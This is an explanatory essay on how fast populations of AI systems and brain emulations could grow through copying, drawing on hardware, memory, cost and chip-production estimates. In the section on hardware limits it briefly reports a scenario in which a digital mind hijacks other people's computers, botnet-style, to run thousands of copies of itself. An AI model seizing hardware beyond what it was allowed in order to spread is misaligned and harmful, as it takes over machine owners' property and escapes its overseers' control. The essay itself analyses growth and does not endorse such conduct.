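# How fast populations of digital minds could grow through copying

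## What it means for a population of minds to grow by copying

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on computer hardware. It could be an AI system, which engineers design and train, or a brain emulation (an "em"), which simulates a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce that person's behavior. AI systems already run in huge numbers, though people disagree about which of them, if any, are minds. Human brain emulation is still hypothetical. Populations of digital minds interest economists because copies could work for wages, and philosophers because copies might have interests that count morally. The arithmetic of population growth is the same whether or not digital minds are conscious.

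Emulations and AIs multiply in much the same way, since each is a file that a computer executes. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can start another copy. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) accordingly treats copyability as an advantage that both would have over humans. The largest difference between them is how much hardware one mind needs. Sotala cites 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second) for an emulation running in real time, and figures as low as 10^11 FLOP/s for an AI, whose designers may use any algorithm that works. This gap of up to fourteen orders of magnitude greatly affects how many minds a given stock of hardware can run, but it does not change the way their number grows.

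### Storing a copy and running one

Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, illustrates what copying involves. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and fits on an ordinary consumer disk. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 21 minutes, but transfers inside a data center can be much faster. In *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), LMSYS, a group that develops software for running models, describes a method that cut the time for sending new parameters to a running 1-trillion-parameter model from 53 seconds to 7.2. According to Moonshot's documentation for its tool *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), updating the same model across thousands of chips takes about 20 seconds.

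A new file costs almost nothing, but a running copy, meaning one instance of a digital mind that a computer is executing, occupies chips and memory and draws electricity for as long as it runs. The *Kimi K3* model card, for example, lists as compatible a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips, which is data-center equipment. A copy's hosting cost, which someone must pay for as long as it runs, is the full cost per unit of time, including hardware, power, building and upkeep.

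The number of running copies also differs from the number of times someone has loaded the file, because one loaded file can support many copies at once. LMSYS (2026) got about 423 tokens (word fragments) per second from Kimi K3 when the model handled a single stream of text, and up to 2,808 per second from each chip in a setup built for high total output.

A mathematical project shows how quickly a running population can appear. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The effort used up to 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and reached its result in 88 hours. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes the company's figure of roughly 130 billion output tokens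 for this problem. He also notes that 300 billion tokens, the total for all the problems OpenAI tried, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a released model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent per hour if all 10,000 ran the whole time. This is a customer's price for a different model, so it gives only a rough idea of the hosting cost. When a run like this ends, the running population falls to zero and the spending stops, but the stored model can be run again.

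### Human reproduction and the Duplicator

Human reproduction is much slower than copying. Gestation takes nine months, and Sotala points out that a child then needs close to two or even three decades to become capable of productive work, depending on the work. He cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child in the United States over 18 years, based on 2010 figures. Each new person must also be educated, whereas a copied mind starts with everything the original had learned.

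These delays limit how fast a population can grow. If every woman raises six children to adulthood, three of them daughters, and has them at an average age of 28, the population triples every 28 years, which is growth of about 4 percent a year. Few human populations have sustained even 3 to 4 percent for long. A population doubles in roughly 18 to 23 years at those rates, and takes about 235 years to grow 10,000-fold at 4 percent.

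OpenAI's agents took less than four days, but the comparison makes copying look faster than it would otherwise be, because the company already had the chips. Once existing hardware is full, further copies need more chips. Sotala writes that available hardware limits the size of a digital population, much as food and medicine limit a human one. He imagines a digital mind getting hardware by buying it or by breaking into other people's computers, and he gives a rough estimate for the second method. If the mind could hijack as many machines as the largest criminal networks of the time, if personal computers became a hundred times as powerful, and if one mind needed 10^13 FLOP/s, it could start about 12,000 copies of itself. If each mind needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the same machines could run about 120. Buying hardware has a limit too. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala expects copying to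 be profitable only until the wage of an extra copy falls to the cost of its upkeep, the digital version of a Malthusian equilibrium.

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* is the best-known popular explanation of why copying people would speed up growth. It imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that turns one person into two identical people. Karnofsky assumes a noticeable cost per copy and no limit on the number of copies. His argument relies on a loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. In growth models that contain the whole loop, growth accelerates under plausible assumptions. Karnofsky argues that the loop worked for most of history but broke with the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, after which richer people had fewer children. The Duplicator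 would restore the loop, and he suggests that an economy that now doubles every few decades could then double "every year or month" until it ran into limits of matter or energy.

A footnote gives a numerical example. A hundred people produce 100 units of resources, every 10 units are enough to make one more duplicate, and ideas raise productivity by 5 percent. The population grows by 10 percent in the first year, and the growth rate rises with output per person. Karnofsky's spreadsheet soon reached numbers too large to display, while a version with plain exponential population growth covered about a thousand years without this problem.

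Karnofsky acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find and that economists dispute whether the historical record fits the accelerating pattern. His numbers have another weakness when applied to digital minds. They include a purchase price for each duplicate but no upkeep, so all output can go into making more duplicates. If each person also consumed 0.6 units a year, only 0.4 would be left over, and first-year growth would fall from 10 percent to 4 percent. With an upkeep of 1 unit, growth would be zero. Upkeep is the most important addition to his account because a digital mind costs almost nothing to duplicate but a good deal to keep running.

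### What to count

The number of digital minds depends on what is counted, and the totals can differ by large factors. One can count stored files, running copies, distinct individuals, the human workers needed to do the same work, or the population's total capacity for welfare (how much good or harm its members could experience between them). Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, mainly counts individuals, which he identifies by their relationships and a fairly coherent point of view. One model on one group of chips might therefore count as a hundred different virtual friends. He acknowledges that counting individuals gets awkward when owners can clone a system or split it into branches with separate histories.

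He assumes a virtual friend would be active for 6 hours a week. A company might have one companion model and 28,000 subscribers, each of whom has a friend with its own name, memories and personality.

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored model files | 1, plus backups |
| Distinct individuals | 28,000 |
| Running copies, average over the week | 1,000 |
| Human-equivalent workers, at 40 hours a week | 4,200 |
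| Total capacity for welfare | Unknown, possibly zero |

The counts also need not grow together. If subscribers start talking to their friends for 12 hours a week, the number of running copies doubles but the number of individuals stays the same.

Human-equivalent workers are the least reliable of the countable quantities, because counting them requires a conversion rate between machine output and human thought. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an older forecast about automated AI research, assumes that humans think at 100 tokens a minute and estimates perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents. In the Navier–Stokes run, at most 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens, which at the same rate equals about 246,000 people thinking for 88 hours without a break. This figure measures the volume of text and is very little help in estimating how many mathematicians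 the agents could replace.

Welfare is even harder to estimate. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) raises the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", single digital minds with more than human capacity for welfare, for instance because they have many more experiences per hour. A small population could then have more welfare at stake than a large one. In Shiller's projections, the most numerous kinds of digital mind include characters in games of make-believe, many of which would exist only briefly or now and then. When he makes a crude adjustment, weighting each kind by its hours of activity and by how many mind-like traits it has, virtual friends and robot pets rank highest in the median case.

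Running copies are the natural unit for measuring growth because they take up hardware. Estimating the number of individuals or their welfare requires a further conversion from the number of running copies.

### The accounting identity

Four quantities fix the number of running copies:

running copies = total computing power × share used for minds × utilization ÷ computing power per mind

or, in symbols, N = C × s × u / k. Here C is the peak computing power of all relevant chips, in FLOP/s. The share s is the fraction of it that owners assign to running digital minds, as opposed to training new models or doing something else entirely. Utilization u is the fraction of that assigned peak which does useful work, averaged over time; it is always below 1, because chips wait for data and for customers. The last term, k, is the computing power that one running copy uses. Shiller multiplies and divides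 in nearly the same way but folds utilization into the share.

The growth rate follows in two steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln N = ln C + ln s + ln u − ln k

Differentiating with respect to time turns each term into a proportional growth rate, written g:

g(N) = g(C) + g(s) + g(u) − g(k)

The population's growth rate is thus the sum of the growth rates of computing power, share and utilization, minus g(k), the growth rate of computing power per mind. If each mind comes to need less computing power, g(k) is negative and the population grows faster.

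Some round numbers, chosen only for ease of calculation: let C be 10^22 FLOP/s, s 10 percent, u 40 percent and k 10^15 FLOP/s. Then N is 400,000. Over the next year the stock of chips doubles, owners raise the share to 15 percent, utilization stays put, and better software halves the computing power per mind. The population grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 6, to 2.4 million. In continuous rates that is 0.69 + 0.41 + 0 + 0.69 = 1.79 per year, for a doubling time of about four and a half months. (The rule holds for continuous rates. Adding the yearly percentages, 100 + 50 + 50, would suggest that the population only triples.)

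*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about 10-fold. Together these could support 25-fold yearly growth in the "AI population", which means doubling about every two and a half months. The 10-fold figure may be too high, because it rests mainly on the falling price of a fixed level of performance, and part of that fall probably reflects cheaper chips, which the 2.5-fold figure may already include. Users also tend to move to newer models that need more computing power, as the paper observes, so the computing power used by a typical running copy may not fall nearly that fast.

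Two of the four factors, the share and utilization, can raise the population only up to a point because neither can exceed 1. A rise in the share from 1 percent to 50 percent would multiply the population by 50, but after that the share could at most double. Such a jump could happen quickly if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that the chips already exist when the new mind arrives and their owners switch them over to running it. Caviola and Saad compare this with the release of a ChatGPT model, which reaches hundreds of millions of users as soon as OpenAI deploys it. Growth that continues for decades has to come from more computing power or from minds that each need less of it.

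Total computing power depends on how fast companies can make chips and memory, generate electricity and build data centers, on whether factories can build more factories, and ultimately on physics. The share depends on what an extra copy earns, on whether owners or the minds themselves want more copies, and on law, including limits on copying like those Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed. Utilization depends on memory, software and how evenly demand spreads over the day. If all 28,000 subscribers want to talk at nine in the evening, the company needs far more hardware than 1,000 running copies need.

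Computing power per mind falls with better software and rises when developers choose larger or faster minds. It is also linked to the share of computing power used to run minds. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, training a larger AI model takes more computing power, which leaves less for running "digital workers", but each worker then needs less for complex tasks. Guesses about computing power per mind vary more widely than guesses about the other factors. In Shiller's illustration for 2050, 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s usefully serves digital minds. At 10^18 FLOP/s per mind, that supports 20,000 minds (his text mistakenly says two thousand). At 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, his figure for a small language model from 2023, it supports 14 billion.

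## How many copies existing hardware can run

Researchers have estimated how much computing power a mind needs from the computation a brain performs, from the text a person thinks through in a working day, and from the memory an AI agent occupies while it runs. The resulting population estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because the methods differ in what they count as one mind.

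### Estimates from the brain

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the standard source on the subject. His most direct calculation counts signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what one signal does, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to match the whole brain. After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent.

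A brain emulation needs more computing power because it cannot substitute a more efficient algorithm. Sotala's range for emulations matches figures in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They estimated that an emulation running in real time would need about 10^18 FLOP/s if a network of simple model neurons captures everything that matters, 10^22 if the emulation must follow electrical activity along the branches of each neuron, and 10^25 if it must also follow the cells' chemistry. Nobody knows which level of detail would be enough to reproduce a person's behavior.

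Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is enough for about 116,000 minds, and Carlsmith's signal-counting range gives between 1,200 and 12 million. The same chips could run about 116 emulations of the simplest kind, but not even one that needs 10^22 FLOP/s to run at normal speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips operating in the world at the end of 2025 at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents. At the same utilization, all of them together would have run that one emulation at 30 to 40 percent of normal speed.

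### Estimates from text

Epoch AI also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a human worker would need for a day's work.

Epoch's researchers estimated the daily output in two ways. The first started from OpenAI's chips. Press reports suggested that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44 percent ran models. The researchers assumed that these chips achieved 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, which gave 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, the ones used to produce any given token. Each active parameter requires about 2 FLOP per token, so a token took 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from usage.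 ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens per message comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for customers who reach the model through its programming interface brought the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The estimate assumed that a person thinks at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that figure gives 80 million workers, but this assumes that a GPT-5 token gets as much done as a token of human thought. The researchers therefore added a conversion based on tests by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would cover 2.4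 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

The upper end of the interval is 750 times the lower end, mostly because nobody has a good way to convert AI tokens into an equivalent amount of human thought. The estimate also applies only to tasks that the models can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

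The 7 million is about 70 times a brain-based count of around 100,000 on the same hardware, although Epoch AI, which made the comparison, put the difference at about 500-fold. Even the 70-fold figure overstates the conflict, because each digital worker in this count represents a person who works eight hours a day, while the brain-based count assumes brains that run around the clock. The 116,000 brains would work as many hours as nearly 350,000 people, which reduces the difference to a factor of 20. Running 7 million workers on this hardware implies about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker during working hours, which is within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. The two methods are compatible, given how uncertain both are.

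### Estimates from memory

Both methods treat arithmetic as the limiting resource, but for large language models memory often runs out first. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from its memory. Many copies running together can share one reading, which is why Kimi K3 produced so much more text per chip in the setup built for high total output. But each copy also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for everything the copy has read and written so far, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and two copies can share only the part that covers an identical opening stretch of their texts. Once parameters and caches fill the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory attached to AI chips, any further copy has to rely on much slower memory.

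Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, considers a hypothetical chip with 17.8 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes, and Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for miscellaneous purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes hold the caches of 440 copies, at 25 gigabytes for each copy's text of 20,000 tokens. (The model dimensions he lists would give 250 gigabytes for an uncompressed cache at the same precision, so his figure requires the model to compress its cache about tenfold, as some current designs do.) If each text grew to 200,000 tokens, the chip could run only 44 copies, even though its arithmetic would be just as fast. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or, with each model spread over ten chips, 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

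Agents use more memory than chatbots do. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes agent sessions that run for tens or hundreds of turns and accumulate a long text. Since each turn mostly repeats what the model has already processed, the model can reuse cached results for nearly all of the input, which saves computation but keeps memory occupied. Agents also launch bursts of short-lived sub-agents, so the number of running copies can jump within a task. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agentic coding consumes 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning.

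In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, the most capable available.

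Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye repeated the calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, and got 1.9 billion agents working as many hours as 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this figure as the upper bound.

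| Basis of the estimate | Hardware | What counts as one mind | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s | OpenAI's chips for running models, October 2025 | An emulation running at normal speed | 116 |
| Brain performance at 10^15 FLOP/s | Same | A brain's worth of computation, around the clock | 116,000 |
| Text | Same | A person's eight-hour day, on tasks AI can do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
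| Memory, frontier models | HBM shipped worldwide, 2025 through 2027 | One session running around the clock | 33 to 171 million |
| Memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | Same | 1.9 billion |

The memory-based figures assume that owners use all of the hardware for agents. In a separate estimate of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers, and at that share the frontier count falls to between 7 and 34 million. They also note that slow data-center construction could delay when the chips start work. The count covers only hours and does not convert an hour of an agent's work into an equivalent amount of a person's work, which was the hardest step in the text-based estimate.

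Counting by memory changes the growth rate as well as the level. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between chips, as well as by FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combines the resulting index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, doubling in nearly nine months. In the accounting identity, which measures computing power in FLOP/s, the extra growth would appear as higher utilization, because chips with better memory spend less time waiting for data. This extra growth cannot continue indefinitely, because utilization starts at 5 to 30 percent and can therefore rise by a factor of 20 at most, and perhaps by only 3.

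### The first jump after training

When a developer finishes training a new model, the chips used to train it become available to run it. This capacity is the easiest part of the hardware overhang to calculate.

Let P be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, T the length of training in seconds, and r the number of tokens per second that one running copy produces. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a copy uses 2Pr FLOP/s. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: 2 to make a prediction, and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The whole training run therefore takes 6PD FLOP, and the cluster must have delivered 6PD/T FLOP/s. Dividing what the cluster delivers by what one copy uses gives:

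copies = (6PD / T) ÷ (2Pr) = 3D / (T × r)

The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model needs more computing power per copy but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) can run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. That speed is about 450 words per minute, a little faster than the estimate of human thinking speed above.

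The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient at running it. If utilization falls from 40 percent in training to 10 percent in running, the estimate drops from 580,000 copies to 145,000. Memory limits may lower the number further when copies work with long texts.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually raises the number of copies. In this later stage of training, the model generates attempts at many problems and the training process reinforces the successful ones. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on one takes, so the 3D in the formula becomes 3 times all the tokens trained on plus the number of tokens generated. Suppose this stage takes as much computation as the original training. If the developer fits both into the same 90 days, the cluster must be twice as large and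 can run 1.16 million copies. If the developer keeps the old cluster and trains for 180 days, the number stays at 580,000. Dean expected post-training, which consists largely of reinforcement learning, to take 90 percent or more of all training computation in 2027. With the same 15 trillion tokens of ordinary training and everything done in 90 days, the cluster would be large enough to run at least 5.8 million copies. Many copies would already be running before training ended, because the model has to run to generate attempts.

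### How earlier forecasts have fared

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this kind of reasoning in 2023 to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. The formula gives the same answer for his assumptions, which amount to 10 trillion tokens of data, 115 days of training and 10 tokens per second for each copy. Assuming that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, he estimated 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, and that clusters would reach this size by about 2027.

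Model size did not grow as Davidson supposed. GPT-5 has an estimated 50 to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than the 500 billion he assumed for GPT-4. The number of copies still grew faster than he expected. Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for October 2025 equals 220 million per second, the output of 22 million copies at Davidson's rate of 10 tokens per second. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because he counted only the chips from one training run, and by 2025 OpenAI had a large fleet of chips just for running models.

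In April 2025, Dean made a narrower forecast, covering only the copies that the leading AI company would use to automate its own research, on 6 percent of its computing power. His detailed table has 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027 and 600,000 in the last, while their speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens per second. The document's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The table is the better guide because it includes the calculation. These numbers are much smaller than 22 million mainly because the copies are so fast. In total output, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second equal about 26 million at 10 tokens per second.

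The hardware part of this forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the leading company to use 1 million H100-equivalents on average during 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had gone from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over that year. He expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold per year, but it roughly tripled in 2025.

Both of Dean's figures fall within the range implied by the newer memory-based count. Dean projected that the leading company would have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027, so 6 percent of its share is about 1 percent of the total. One percent of the 33 to 171 million agents in the memory-based count is roughly 300,000 to 2 million. However, that count uses the models of 2026, while Dean assumed that rapid progress in AI research would shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027.

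### Chips now in other uses

A developer could run a valuable new mind on far more chips than the ones that trained it. If OpenAI had moved all of its chips to running models in October 2025, it would have had 2.3 times as many chips running them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. With the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. The rest served smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

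Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, so ownership is more concentrated than use. A few contracts could therefore shift a large part of the world's AI computing power from one use to another.

Seven million digital workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could have supported 175 to 230 million workers, or 25 to 33 times OpenAI's own count, with no new chips. This is an extreme case because it would require stopping all other work on AI chips, and the estimate is at least as uncertain as the 7 million figure.

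These chips are also already in use, so whoever wants them has to outbid the current users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium, and notes that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent that year. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users shift to smaller, cheaper ones. This shift would free hardware for the most valuable copies.

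The leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and expand a third faster than the world as a whole. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent after five. From then on, their growth depends on total chip production. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A new mind could therefore spread further on existing hardware if it arrives while the leading companies still use a minority of the chips than if it arrives after they have taken most of them.

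A company can quickly reassign its own chips, and a large group of agents may need only a small share of them. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced about 35 billion tokens a day. That is less than 0.2 percent of the 19 trillion tokens a day that the company's models were producing a year earlier, in October 2025. Even if each token from the internal model used in the run took ten times as much computing power as a GPT-5 token, the run would have occupied less than 2 percent of the chips OpenAI used to run models that October.

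### The falling price of a copy

The same hardware can also run more copies if each copy needs less of it. Falling prices give a rough idea of how fast this is happening. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Electricity, computing power, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that quickly. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance.

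If hosting costs fall in step with prices, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies today will pay for 13,000 equally capable ones in a year and 169,000 in two. According to Epoch AI, chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective per year, which explains only a small part of the price decline. The remaining drop, roughly tenfold per year, must come from smaller models that reach the same scores, better software for running them, and perhaps thinner profit margins. Thinner margins would lower prices without allowing the same hardware to run more copies.

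The best model keeps changing, so the price of the best available copy can rise even as a fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. The price of a token from one of OpenAI's leading models rose fivefold, from $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025 to $50 per million for GPT-6 Astra, based on the public price Willison used. A better model may need fewer tokens for the same job, so the cost of finished work has probably risen less than that and may have fallen. But customers also give better models longer jobs.

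The memory-based estimates show the same gap. Hardware that can run 33 to 171 million frontier agents can run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so each frontier copy takes up 11 to 58 times as much hardware. How fast the population grows therefore depends on which copies people want. If last year's level of ability is good enough for most work, the number of copies on a constant budget could grow close to 13-fold per year while the price trend lasts. If employers always want the newest model, and each new model needs as much hardware per copy as the one before, the number can grow only as fast as chip capacity, which grew 4.6-fold in the most recent year. Growth will be slower if each new model needs more hardware per copy.

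## How fast chips and memory can be made

AI chips come from a chain of suppliers with very few companies at each step. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out that production can expand only as fast as the slowest step.

### From lithography machines to servers

The most complex machine in a chip factory is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which forms features smaller than a virus on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Its customers include TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all AI chips. TSMC said in October 2026 that chipmaking equipment was still in tight supply, according to 박's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026), a Korean report on TSMC's earnings call.

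TSMC makes the logic die, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Nvidia, Google and other designers spend a year or longer on a cutting-edge design before sending the factory a layout file, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the policy institute IAPS. TSMC builds the dies on wafers, slices of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Defects spoil some dies, so output depends on both the number of wafers and the yield (the share of dies that work). Epoch AI estimates that the world supply of advanced wafers for 2025's chips was 3.2 to 3.5 million, about 90 percent of it from TSMC. Advanced wafers are those made with the 3- to 5-nanometer generations of manufacturing, which the leading AI chips used.

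TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, but the company is now building much faster. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of the same call, reports nearly 25 construction projects under way. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Its second Arizona factory, where workers are installing the machines, should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027. A newly planned 3-nanometer factory should follow in the first half of 2028.

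The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply by stacking DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers also use. Micron put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI multiplied chip shipments by each chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory per second, and estimated a total supply of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Memory bandwidth has grown faster than computing power, which helps explain why capacity for running agents has also outgrown computing power. A new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI.

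TSMC then joins logic dies and memory stacks in a single package, using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), so that data can move quickly between them. TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put that capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives about 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a planned 260,000 by 2028. New packaging machines arrive at least seven to nine months after TSMC orders them, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) says that a new plant takes three years to reach full output, and that larger packages with more memory lower each machine's hourly output.

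Finished chips go into servers, together with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. A factory makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If TSMC starts more wafers today, and has the memory and packaging capacity to finish them, customers get more chips in about four months and then have to install them.

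These delays make rapid growth hard to plan. If the total computing power of the chips made each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, as it has recently, it will be more than six times as high in two years. Better designs supply part of the increase, but the rest requires new factories, which chipmakers have to pay for well before they know how many chips customers will want.

### How the stock of chips grows

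The world's stock of computing power follows a simple equation:

next year's stock = surviving stock + new production

The table applies it to round numbers close to recent estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. Production grows 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and then stays level. Every chip works for the same number of years, either five or three, and then stops.

| Year | New production | Stock at year's end, five-year life | Stock at year's end, three-year life |
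|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 39 |
| 2027 | 62.5 | 102.5 | 97.5 |
| 2028 | 62.5 | 164 | 150 |
| 2029 | 62.5 | 222.5 | 187.5 |
| 2030 | 62.5 | 275 | 187.5 |
| 2031 | 62.5 | 312.5 | 187.5 |

If chips last five years, those less than a year old make up about 60 percent of the stock at the end of 2027, and those less than two years old make up 85 percent. A three-year life makes the stock only 5 percent smaller, because few of the chips are more than three years old. Lifetime matters far more once production levels off. The stock then keeps rising for a few years, until new chips only replace old ones. It settles at yearly production multiplied by working life, which is 312.5 million chips with a five-year life and 187.5 million with a three-year life.

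Sales so far look like the early rows of the table. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's and Google's chips added about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2024, some 60 percent more than in 2022 and 2023 combined. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those chips provided 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than Nvidia's and Google's chips added in 2022 and 2023 combined.

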